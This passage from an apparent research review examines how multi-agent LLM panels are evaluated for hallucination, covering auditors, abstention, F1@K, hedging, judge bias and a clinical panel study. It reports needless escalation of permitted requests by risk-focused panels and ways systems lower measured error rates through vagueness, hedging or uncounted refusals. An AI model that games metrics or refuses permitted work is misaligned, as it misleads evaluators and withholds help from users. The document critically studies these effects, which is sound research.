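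Using an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. Giving the 27B judge a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor produced the largest improvement to a judge, raising its correct verdicts from 156 to 186, the same number the 9B judge reached alone. Designers should therefore choose an auditor by testing how well it judges similar evidence, rather than by its size or maker.

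### When the evidence is missing

To test abstention directly, the researchers removed the fact-checkers' notes on each claim and left only passages written for other claims, so a careful system should usually have abstained. The 9B judge decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the all-9B Tribunal decided 38, a difference that could be chance. With 9B proposers and a 27B auditor, the Tribunal decided 25. The 27B judge alone decided 21, so a model that abstains more readily did at least as well without any roles.

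One packet concerned the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It included a note about a prank website called React 365, written for an unrelated story. Both 9B proposers quoted the note as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the code issued a certificate. The quotation was genuine but had nothing to do with animals, and the 27B auditor rejected it.

Between 63% and 81% of the decisions in this test matched the fact-checkers' verdicts, depending on the system. The models may have remembered the answers, or some of the other passages may have been relevant.

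### The earlier version with retrieved pages

In an earlier comparison, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the judge and the Tribunal web pages retrieved from an archive, and the Tribunal could search for more. The 9B model again filled every role. On two sets of 100 claims, the Tribunal got 47 and 36 right, and the judge got 50 and 39. Both did worse than answering "refuted" every time, which would have got 66 and 60 right.

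The Tribunal used 12 to 13 times as many model calls as the judge. In one set, it failed to finish 11 cases and abstained on 31. In the other, it failed to finish eight and abstained on 42. With fixed packets, failures fell to at most one case in a hundred, but abstentions remained common. This suggests that searching and long pages caused the failures, and that the strict audit caused the abstentions.

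Letting certificates override the judge's verdicts raised the score on the second set from 39 to 42, but the researchers found that two of the three corrections rested on faulty reasoning. All 22 wrong certificates in that set concerned claims that the judge also got wrong, which suggests that the roles shared the judge's blind spots.

Both comparisons test verification: the systems judged claims that people had already made, so they weren't writing answers in which they could make up a figure. They also had documents to quote, which a closed-book panel lacks. Without documents, the code would have nothing to check quotations against, and the auditor would have to rely on what it learned about metformin from its training data.

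### Rescuing a correct minority

A two-vote rule discards a right answer that only one agent gives, but an auditor can keep it if its reasoning is better. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) break each agent's reasoning into steps and merge the matching steps into a tree. Where the agents diverge, an auditor compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses a branch. They also trained the auditor on examples of right and wrong branches so that it would not simply follow the majority.

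The method beat majority voting by 3.2 points on average in tests with small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in four multi-agent systems. An ordinary LLM judge did no better than majority voting. Majority voting fails by definition when the majority is wrong. In such cases, when at least one agent was right, the method recovered the correct answer 65.4% of the time on GSM8K and 81.8% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems.

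The advantage was smaller on questions that depend more on knowledge, at about 3 to 5.5 points on GSM8K and 1 to 2 on MMLU. A figure recalled from memory, such as the 12%, usually has no reasoning steps to compare.

### Agents that decide when to abstain

A final agent can also withhold the whole answer. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces two ways for models to help one another decide when to do this.

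In the cooperative method, a model answers a question, several reviewers comment on the answer, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The reviewers may be other models, or the same model acting as experts in different fields and writing down information about the topic before commenting. In the competitive method, other models write alternative answers with supporting passages. The original model answers again after reading each passage, and the system abstains if the answer changes most of the time. A model's tendency to adopt others' answers can ruin a debate, but this method uses it as a sign that the original answer was unreliable.

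Across three models and four tasks, one of the two methods gave the most reliable answers in nine of the 12 combinations. "Reliable" here means that a high share of the answers given were right, which a system can achieve by answering very little. For ChatGPT on MMLU, the published scores imply the following split:

| Method | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Withheld a right answer | Withheld a wrong answer |
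|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency with a cut-off | 61% | 19% | 7% | 13% |
| Cooperative, one model in expert roles | 54% | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| Competitive | 32% | 2% | 38% | 28% |

The competitive method nearly eliminated wrong answers, but it withheld more right answers than it gave. The cooperative method halved the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by seven points. That might be a good trade for a question about drug doses. Unlike the collaborative methods, the self-consistency method needed questions with known answers to choose its cut-off.

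Reviewers drawn from the same model and given expert roles worked better than reviewers drawn from other models for ChatGPT, but worse for the weaker Mistral-7B. On MMLU, 84.1% of the accepted answers were right when ChatGPT was reviewed by ChatGPT in expert roles, and 78.0% when it was reviewed by other models. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 57.1% with expert roles and 68.8% with other models. Weaker models may have more to gain from reviewers with knowledge they lack.

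Feng and colleagues also had the system retrieve a document when the model abstained. The model then tried again, and could still abstain if the document didn't help. This cut the rate of wrong answers by up to 56.6%.

These models are old, but the Tribunal experiment suggests that newer ones still have trouble telling when they should abstain. The 27B Qwen judge abstained more than the 9B judge both when the evidence was missing from the packet and when it was there.

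### Roles that only add caution

Specialists assigned to look for risks can make a panel more hesitant without improving its judgement. In *DiscernBench*, agents face 2,400 workplace requests based on real incident reports and must comply, refuse or escalate. The panel has three specialists, who look for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight. A final responder reads their advice and decides.

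| System, averaged over eight models | Correct decisions | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist checking all three risks, then a responder | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists, then a responder | 55.5% | 28.3% |

Needless escalation here is the share of requests that the system escalated when it should have complied or refused. Asking one agent to check for all three risks quadrupled this share, and dividing the same checks among three agents nearly doubled it again.

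Much of the increase came from how the responder treated disagreement. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone specialist's recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but followed a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. A majority vote among the specialists produced less needless escalation for most models. But responders varied widely. Llama-3.2-3B followed lone recommendations to comply 80.5% of the time, and its final decisions were far more accurate than a majority vote.

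The researchers deliberately gave every specialist a reason to object, so the result applies to this design and not to panels in general. A medical panel made up of a fact-checker, a safety reviewer and a sceptic would also lean towards objecting. If its moderator removed every claim that drew a single objection, it might well remove the invented 12%, but it would also remove a true warning about kidney disease that any agent doubted.

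## Telling fewer fabrications from a change in style

A panel can lower its measured hallucination rate without becoming less likely to fabricate. It can make fewer or vaguer claims, hedge them so that the scorer skips them, or refuse to answer more often. It can also adopt an expert tone that an LLM judge mistakes for accuracy. No single score detects all of these changes, and some detect one but improve because of another.

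### A lower rate with fewer facts

Suppose a single agent answers a question about the diabetic patient with 20 atomic claims, four of them false, for a hallucination rate of 20%. A panel answers the same question with 10 of those claims, one of them false, for a rate of 10%. The panel's rate is half the single agent's, but the panel left out seven of the 16 true claims along with three of the false ones.

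Precision is the share of claims that are true, and the hallucination rate is one minus precision. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used form of claim-by-claim scoring, warns that a model can raise its precision by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts. A fair score also has to reward how much an answer tells the reader.

Wei and colleagues proposed such a score in 2024, in work that also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, a system that checks each claim with web searches. As *FactReasoner* (2025) sets it out, an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* are true, gets

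*P* = *S*/*T*, *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is precision, *R* is recall, and *K* is the number of true claims that earns full recall. An answer with no true claims scores zero. With *K* = 16, the single agent has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.89. The panel has a precision of 0.9 but a recall of 9/16, or 0.56, so its F1@K is 0.69.

The result depends on *K*. If *K* were 9, meaning that nine true claims were enough for a full answer, the panel would win by 0.95 to 0.89. It wins for every *K* up to 10 and loses for every larger *K*. Researchers have used very different values. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be factual, asked for as many details as possible and used *K* = 100. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used 20 and 19, the median numbers of claims in an earlier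 set of answers. Researchers studying panels should therefore choose *K* before anyone sees the results, and report the number of true claims beside the score.

F1@K also gives every true claim the same weight, so adding irrelevant true claims can raise the score. Amatya and colleagues retested five ways of training single models to be more factual and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on a common benchmark. One method rewarded any claim that evidence supported, whether or not it answered the question, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. For a clinical question, it would help to also check each answer against a short list of facts that any good answer must contain, because F1@K would count a warning about kidney disease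 and a remark about the history of metformin equally.

### Why shorter answers contain fewer errors

Asking a single model to be brief is enough to lower its hallucination rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. About 5.5% of claims were wrong in 100-word biographies, 7.8% in 200-word ones and 9.5% in those of around 500 words. In descriptions of other subjects, such as a virus, the error rate rose from 1.9% at 100 words to 3.1% at 500.

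Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes cause later ones by changing a detail in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and letting the model continue. The rest was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% after the original, so early mistakes did not make later text less accurate. The amount of text already written didn't matter either. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between topics. The best explanation is that the model produces its most reliable facts about a topic first and less reliable ones later.

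A moderator that writes a short final answer could therefore roughly halve the error rate without any agent on the panel detecting an error. Readers who wanted a short answer would still benefit, but telling a single agent to be brief would achieve the same reduction with far less computation.

A shorter answer can also look more accurate because of how the judge scores it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers from three small open models to questions with short reference answers. The human annotator found no hallucination in 499 of them. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 when told to flag anything the reference did not support. When told to flag only contradictions and specific untrue claims, it flagged 76, but it missed 47 hallucinated answers, up from 4.

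Most of the false alarms under the stricter instruction seem to come from true details that the reference didn't mention. In a separate test, Valjakka and colleagues deleted the extra detail from a set of answers. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, even though the deletions didn't correct any errors.

Fabrication rates like those of Jang and colleagues have the same weakness, since a moderator can lower them by removing obscure but true details. Jang and colleagues don't measure omissions, so we can't tell from their rates how much correct information a panel discarded.

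### Vague and hedged claims

An agent can make the same number of claims but word them more vaguely, so that they are less likely to be wrong. "About 12% of patients stop taking metformin within a month" might become "Some patients stop taking metformin early", which is almost certainly true. The answer still makes one claim on the subject, so precision and F1@K both rise, but the reader no longer has a figure to use or check.

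*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) notes that a model can become more factual without abstaining by being vague, and that counting claims does not measure how informative they are. The study therefore had two people rate the level of detail in 100 biographies on a three-point scale, regardless of whether the details were true. A study of panels could do the same, or count the names, dates and figures in each answer.

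Hedging keeps the detail but states it less firmly. Suppose the single agent puts "it is possible that" before each of its four false claims, and the scorer ignores hedged claims. The 16 claims left to score are all true, so the agent's hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero and its F1@K rises from 0.89 to 1, even though it has no new information about the patient or the drug.

The hedges might still be useful. If an agent hedged four of its 20 claims at random, the measured rate would on average stay at a fifth of the remaining claims. An agent that hedges mainly on false claims must have some idea which ones are doubtful, and its warnings help the reader. But some scorers count a hedged claim as true instead of skipping it, since it is always "possible" that 12% of patients stop. Under that rule, an agent could score a rate of zero by hedging everything.

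A better procedure is to score each claim's truth and wording separately. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt for an LLM to rate a statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1, with "almost certain" scoring higher than "a very good chance". Researchers could then report one error rate for firm claims and another for hedged ones. The prompt assigns the top score of 1 to answers that avoid the question, so refusals should be counted separately.

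*Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) shows how much a combined score can obscure. Each of 310 requests passed through three Llama 3.1 agents in sequence. The first was told to sound fully confident, give specific details and avoid disclaimers. The second replaced unsupported claims with cautious wording, and the third wrote the final answer. A fourth copy of the same model then scored the text from each stage.

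The overall hallucination score improved by 6.1% of its possible range. A single component, which rewards hedging and statements that something isn't real, accounted for 83.5% of that improvement. The component for the density of unverified factual claims fell only from 0.480 to 0.474. This suggests that the reviewers changed how the answers presented their claims much more than they changed the claims themselves.

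That breakdown changed when Gosmar and Dahl rescored the same texts with a revised prompt and three judges. The density of unverified claims fell by between 0.099 and 0.181, up to 30 times as much as in the original scoring, while the hedging component hardly changed across all the requests. The researchers could check the components against human labels only for final answers about invented items, where the hedging component matched people's judgements and the claim-density component did not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether review reduced unsupported claims. Even a clear reduction would be weak evidence for panels, because the designers had told the first agent to sound sure of things it didn't know.

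### Refusals and penalties for wrong answers

Many scores count only the questions a system attempts, so refusing hard questions raises the score. Amatya and colleagues found an example in KnowRL, one of the training methods they retested. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the trained model declined most questions and the metric excluded refusals. A model that answers two of 100 questions correctly would score 2% if it attempted all of them and 5.7% if it attempted only 35.

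Counting refusals as failures has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, therefore reports accuracy on all questions, accuracy on attempted questions, and the share of questions not attempted. These figures show whether a system has started answering more or less often, but not whether the change was worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that does. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that the prompt states. If an agent has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

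*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the agent's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*, so the agent should answer only then. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75, and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

An invented example shows how the rule separates knowledge from caution. Suppose a system faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on another 40 and a 10% chance on the last 20. A better-informed system has an 80% chance on the middle group and is otherwise the same. The table gives the expected results:

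| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, *t* = 0 | Score, *t* = 0.5 | Score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original knowledge, answers all 100 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Original knowledge, answers its surest 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Original knowledge, answers its surest 40 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Better knowledge, answers its surest 80 | 68 | 12 | 20 | 68 | 56 | 32 |

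With the original knowledge, the best policy depends on the threshold. Answering everything is best at *t* = 0, answering 80 questions is best at 0.5, and answering 40 is best at 0.75. A panel that had only become more cautious would likewise do worse than a single agent at low thresholds and better at high ones. The better-informed system is best at all three thresholds, even though it gives three times as many wrong answers as the most cautious one.

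At *t* = 0.9, the better-informed system would score −40 if it still answered 80 questions, and the most cautious system would score 0. The prompt should state the threshold because a system could then adjust to the higher penalty by answering only its surest 40 questions, which would also score 0.

Under this rule, the best method in Feng and colleagues' abstention results, from the early work on groups of models, depends on the threshold *t*. With ChatGPT on MMLU, self-consistency with a cut-off gave 61 right and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, reviewers in expert roles gave 54 and 10, and the competitive method gave 32 and 2. At *t* = 0, self-consistency scores highest with 61, against 54 for the expert reviewers and 32 for the competitive method. At 0.5, the expert reviewers narrowly lead with 44, against 42 for self-consistency and 30 for the competitive method. At 0.75, the competitive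 method leads with 26, against 24 for the expert reviewers and 4 for self-consistency. Extra caution would produce the same pattern, so these figures give no reason to think that the reviewers recovered facts ChatGPT had failed to use.

The same rule applies to each claim in a long answer, with a score of 0 for any claim the agent leaves out. In the example about the diabetic patient, the single agent scores 12 at *t* = 0.5 and the panel scores 8. At *t* = 0.75, the single agent scores 4 and the panel scores 6. Their scores are equal at *t* = 0.7, because 70% of the claims that the panel dropped were true. The shorter answer is therefore better only if a false claim does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a true one does good. That may well be so for a drug dose, but it is a judgement about how the answer will be used, not evidence that the panel hallucinates less.

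### Equal coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Researchers can compare two systems with different coverage by keeping the same number of each one's most confident answers. In the table above, the most cautious system is right on 90% of the questions it answers and the better-informed one on 85%, so accuracy on attempted questions favours the cautious system even though it knows less. If both answer 80 questions, the better-informed system leads 85% to 75%.

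For long answers, researchers can compare precision at the same number of claims, or the number of false claims at the same number of true ones. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) takes a similar approach with a model trained to meet a requested level of accuracy, plotting how informative its answers are at each level. A real improvement moves the whole curve outward, while added caution moves a system along its existing curve. At the strictest level, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs gave some information and contained only verified facts. The baseline methods produced no fully factual outputs.

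A system can improve at equal coverage without gaining new knowledge. The model in *Factuality on Demand* learned from examples with the least certain details removed, so it became better at choosing what to leave out. A panel could help in the same way, by using disagreements between agents to identify doubtful claims. Readers would benefit from fewer false claims for the same number of true ones, even if the panel recovered no extra facts.

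Needless abstentions are hard to identify because nobody knows for certain which questions a model could have answered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) treats the decision to answer as a prediction that the model knows the answer, and separates abstentions on questions the model knows from abstentions on those it doesn't. It points out that the difficulty of identifying needless abstentions largely goes away when the methods being compared use the same underlying model. The main comparison should therefore use the same model for the panel and the single agent, even if the designer later wants to mix models.

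Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. If an agent says it is 80% sure of each of 50 claims, about 40 should be true. Many models don't give percentages, and a percentage in every sentence would make an answer tiresome to read. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking behaviour instead, by giving a system several confidence thresholds for answering and comparing its accuracy and error rates across them. A well-calibrated system's answers should be right at least 90% of the time at a threshold of *t* = 0.9, and it should answer more questions as the threshold falls.

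Calibration is a demanding test for a panel because its agents tend to agree more after discussion, whether or not they are right. A moderator that treats agreement as confidence could therefore report higher confidence without being more accurate. Measuring calibration would reveal this problem even if the panel's overall accuracy stayed the same.

### When the judge rewards an expert tone

Specialist roles change the style of an answer. Xiao and colleagues found that these roles raised judged depth but not judged accuracy. A judge that mistakes depth for accuracy could therefore rate a panel's answers as more accurate when only their style has changed.

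*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models as judges on 500 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, for each of several styles. In one test, a model had added made-up citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 only 51.0%, which is close to chance.

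Other changes misled the judges less often. When the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant, they chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time. With professional formatting, they did so 91% to 98% of the time. A panel is therefore more likely to be misled by signs of expertise, such as references, than by a confident tone, and a model told to act as a medical specialist may well produce more of these signs. The judge would then treat an invented reference as a mark of quality, although a reader would count it as a fabrication.

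Warning the judges about false authority raised their scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. However, the answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a judge could do better on this test just by marking down answers with citations. Doing so would make it worse at judging answers with genuine references.

Labels have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%. Labelling the first answer as a human's instead shifted them by 7%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including biases towards length, authority and assertiveness, and found that strong judges were still susceptible to several.

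Most of these experiments asked a judge to compare whole answers. A judge that checks single claims against a reference should be less susceptible, because it sees less style and more evidence. But evidence doesn't remove the problem completely. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but after reading a false note from a supposed expert, it failed the run and lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70.

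Hedging can raise or lower a judge's score. A judge that scores whole answers may penalise uncertain wording, a tendency *Grounded but Not Immune* reports from earlier work. A scorer that checks each claim separately may skip the hedged sentence. The same answers from a panel that hedges more could therefore look worse by the first measure and better by the second.

### The controls a study needs

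A comparison between an ordinary single agent and a full panel changes the length, caution, style, roles and amount of computation all at once. The controls below separate them:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A single agent told to be brief and cautious | An improvement from fewer claims, more hedging or more refusals |
| The same panel without its role text | An improvement from having several agents, whatever their roles |
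| A single agent with an equal budget | An improvement from extra attempts or longer reasoning |
| Answers rewritten in one neutral style and scored blind | A judge's preference for expert tone, citations or layout |
| Invented entities and withheld evidence | A low rate that depends on the system happening to know the answers |
| Counts of errors repaired and introduced | A net figure that hides new errors or lost facts |
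| Human labels for a sample from every condition | A judge that is harsher on one system's answers than on another's |

The brief, cautious agent should match the panel's length and coverage as closely as possible. In the running example, that means asking it for its ten surest claims. If one of those ten is false, the panel does no better than an instruction. Testing the agent at several lengths would be better still, because it would show the trade-off between true and false claims that the panel has to beat.

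Removing the role text should eliminate only the words that make one agent a diagnostician and another a pharmacist, and leave the agents, the number of calls and the moderator's rules the same. If the moderator has an instruction to discard claims with only one supporter, the panel without roles needs it too. Otherwise, the comparison would attribute the effect of a voting rule to the roles.

For long answers, the equal-budget control should also filter individual claims. One agent could write several drafts from the same prompt, and a final call could keep the claims that appear in at least two of them. This would give the single agent the same filter as the panel, whereas a vote on only the recommended drug would not. The budget should include the tokens that agents use to read one another's messages.

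Rewriting answers in a neutral style can introduce errors. A language model asked to remove jargon might also remove a qualification or correct a false claim. A safer method is to extract the claims first, record how firmly the agent asserted each one, and present them in the same plain form. The person or model scoring the claims shouldn't know which system they came from. Someone also has to compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals. Yin and colleagues did this for 50 examples of each new style and confirmed that the rewriting preserved the factual content.

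Questions about invented entities test how a system responds when there are no facts about the subject. Gosmar and Dahl used 93 requests about invented items, such as a 2017 Geneva Protocol legalising predictive sentencing worldwide. Three people labelled the final answers. By majority label, the system treated the item as real in 10 answers, in 56 it denied that the item existed or said it couldn't verify it, and in 27 it discussed the topic without saying anything about the item.

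The failure rate is 11% if only answers that treat the item as real count as failures, and 40% if every answer that doesn't warn the user counts. The original LLM judge scored silent answers, which neither endorse the item nor warn about it, more like denials than endorsements, while two of the later judges gave them scores near zero. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether silence counts as a success. The human annotators also disagreed about how many answers treated the item as real, with their estimates ranging from 6.5% to 19.4%.

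Each invented entity needs to be paired with a real but obscure one, to measure how often the system denies things that exist. When a system works from documents, testers can withhold the evidence instead of inventing an entity, as Pavlíček and colleagues did in their fact-checking test.

Counting repairs and new errors requires matching the claims in the first drafts with those in the final answer. If the panel's single false claim was one of the original four, the panel removed three errors. If it is new, the panel removed all four and invented another. Both cases give the same 10% rate, but the second is riskier because more rounds of revision might keep adding false claims. The count should also separate errors the panel corrected from those it deleted or hedged, and include the true claims it lost.

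### Why the judge needs checking in every condition

Human validation usually produces one figure for how often the judge agrees with people. That figure isn't enough to compare two systems. Suppose a share *q* of claims is really false, the judge flags a share *s* of the false ones, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones. The measured rate is then

*m* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

If the judge catches the same share of false claims (*s*) and wrongly flags the same share of true claims (*f*) for both systems, its mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller but can't create one. If *s* or *f* differs between the systems, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose 20% of the claims made by a single agent and by a panel are false, and the judge catches 90% of the false claims from each. If it wrongly flags 15% of the single agent's true claims, perhaps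 because they contain more obscure detail, but only 5% of the panel's, the measured hallucination rates are 30% and 22%. The panel then appears to reduce hallucinations by more than a quarter, even though both systems hallucinate at the same rate.

Differences of this size do occur. Even with Valjakka and colleagues' better instruction, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 6% of correct answers from Gemma-2-9B and 22% of those from Mistral-7B. By the human labels, Mistral hallucinated in 51% of its answers and Gemma in 38%, a gap of 13 points, but by GPT-5-mini's labels the gap was 19 points. Llama-3-8B was a much worse judge and would have put Mistral's rate at about 13%. These differences are between backbone models, and a panel and a single agent with the same backbone may be more alike. But their answers still differ in length and style, so it is worth checking whether the judge's error rates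 differ between them.

Factuality scores depend on the checking procedure as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic methods with human labels for 786 claims in biographies. FActScore agreed with the human labels on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84%, and their own method on 89%. FActScore did worst mainly because it checked claims against only one Wikipedia page per person, so it marked a true statement about an actor's film as unsupported when only the film's own page mentioned it. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, *K* or the judge affected results more than any of the training methods did.

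*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as LLM ones. Human annotators should therefore see the neutral versions, without the system's name, and should be able to look claims up.

### Results that would show a real reduction

A convincing panel would make fewer false claims without losing true ones. The table returns to the single agent's 20 claims and adds two panels that do this:

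| Answer | True claims | False claims | Hallucination rate | F1@K, *K* = 16 | Score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.89 | 4 |
| Panel that drops true and false claims | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.69 | 6 |
| Panel that drops only false claims | 16 | 1 | 6% | 0.97 | 13 |
| Panel that replaces false claims with true ones | 19 | 1 | 5% | 0.97 | 16 |

The last two panels have lower hallucination rates than the single agent, higher F1@K and higher scores at any threshold above zero. At *t* = 0, where false claims carry no penalty, the panel that drops only false claims ties with the single agent. F1@K barely distinguishes the two panels, because recall reaches its maximum of 1 at 16 true claims. The number of true claims does distinguish them, and it shows whether the panel recovered facts or only suppressed errors, either of which would be a real reduction in hallucination.

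Researchers would need to see that pattern across many questions, since three fewer errors in a single answer could easily be luck. The pattern should hold when the panel is compared with both the brief, cautious agent and the equal-budget agent, once all the answers have the same style. It should also appear in both the human labels and the judge's. On questions about invented entities, the panel should fabricate less often while still answering the matching questions about real ones.

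To credit the specialist roles, a study must also show that the panel with roles beats the same panel without them. If both do equally well, the reduction is still real, but it comes from the extra agents or the rules for combining their work. If the panel wins only at high thresholds and the cautious single agent matches it there, a designer can get the same benefit by changing one instruction.

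## Whole panels tested for hallucination without retrieval

A direct test of a panel runs the whole system and counts the false claims in its output. Jang and colleagues point out in their October 2026 clinical study that few studies check the explanation as well as the answer. A panel can choose the right drug and still falsely tell a doctor that 12% of patients stop taking it, so Jang and colleagues scored every claim in the written reasoning. The diagnostician, pharmacist and fact-checker in the running example come from this study.

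### How the clinical test worked

The experiment compared four systems. The single agent is one call to a model told it is a careful medical expert. The panel has the three specialists and a moderator with a two-vote rule. The debate has three agents with the same role as the single agent, two rounds of revision and an aggregator. The layered system, which the study calls hierarchical, starts with three drafts. For answering questions, a first-principles reasoner, a fact-checker and a safety-minded clinician write the drafts. For finding errors in a document, three fact-checkers write them, each looking for different kinds of error. Three more agents then each write an improved answer from all the drafts, and an aggregator combines these answers.

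Each system ran on one backbone at a time: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B or the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. There were three tasks with 200 items each:

- MedExpQA consists of medical exam questions with several options and a human-written explanation of the right one.
- EHRNoteQA asks about a particular patient and supplies the hospital's discharge notes.
- MIMIC-DI supplies a short account of a hospital stay and a discharge summary, and the system has to find every statement in the summary that the account doesn't support and give its reasons.

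Only the exam questions are a closed-book test. The other two tasks put a document in the prompt, so they measure faithfulness errors instead.

The judge, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. On exam claims, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 between the two people and averaged 0.55 between the judge and each person. For conflicts with the document, the figures were 0.44 and 0.49, and for conflicts within an answer, 0.41 and 0.44. All of these values are modest, so the judge did not meet a high standard by matching human agreement.

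The annotators, who were two of the study's authors, didn't know which system had written each claim. But for exam claims, they checked only the verdict the judge gave before consulting the collection of medical passages. No human checked the later step, where the judge decides whether an unsettled claim counts as supported, contradicted or fabricated. The agreement figures combine all the systems, so they can't be used to tell whether the judge was harsher on one system's style of answer than on another's.

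### Better answers without fewer hallucinations

Testing three group systems with four models on three tasks gave 36 comparisons with a single agent. The group did better at the task itself in 23 of them, compared with about 18 expected by chance. Some of the gains were tiny. For example, DeepSeek alone answered 175 of the 200 exam questions correctly, and its best group system answered 179. The gain was larger on the search for unsupported statements, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 0.415 to 0.497. That score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding errors and avoiding false alarms.

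Hallucination followed a different pattern. In 24 of the 36 comparisons, the difference between the group and the single agent could have been due to chance. Of the other 12, the group hallucinated less in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and more in eight, spread across the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in 36 comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain all 12.

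The table below shows hallucination rates on the exam questions for the models at the two extremes. The seven-agent columns come from a follow-up experiment.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Layered | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
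| Single agent, for comparison | 15.3% | 15.3% | 29.7% | 29.7% |

In an answer with 20 claims, GPT-5.4-mini alone would make about 3.1 false or unsupported claims, and its panel about 2.6. Debate would add about one such claim to each Llama answer. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between the two models, so a designer using Llama would do far better to switch to GPT-5.4-mini without a panel than to add two more agents and a moderator.

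Fabrications fell from 11.0% to 9.6% of claims in GPT-5.4-mini's panel, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The moderator could have produced this drop just by removing obscure but correct details. The fall in contradictions, from 4.2% to about 3.5%, is better evidence that the panel removed errors, but it is only about one claim in 140.

Models that did better at a task generally hallucinated less, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97 on the three tasks. This relationship disappeared when Jang and colleagues compared the four systems built on a single model, so a panel that raises accuracy may not reduce hallucination. The correlations within single models ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, though with only four points each they could easily take almost any value. There were exceptions between models too. DeepSeek answered more exam questions correctly than GPT-5.4-mini,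 yet 20.3% of its claims were hallucinated.

### DeepSeek's panel and the two kinds of error

The panel reduced DeepSeek's contradictions (claims that a reference refutes) from 5.6% to 4.9% of all claims, but increased its fabrications (claims that no reference can settle) from 14.7% to 17.4%. The total error rate rose from 20.3% to 22.3%, but a study that counted only contradictions would have reported an improvement.

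This result is strange because the moderator is supposed to discard any claim that only one specialist produced. Perhaps the specialists, all copies of DeepSeek, produced the same unsupported claims, or the moderator added some of its own while writing the final output.

Alternatively, the panel may have fabricated no more claims than the single agent. If a single agent makes 20 claims and fabricates three of them, its rate is 15%. If the moderator then drops three true claims and keeps everything else, the rate rises to three in 17, or 17.6%, an increase about as large as DeepSeek's. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of claims per answer would.

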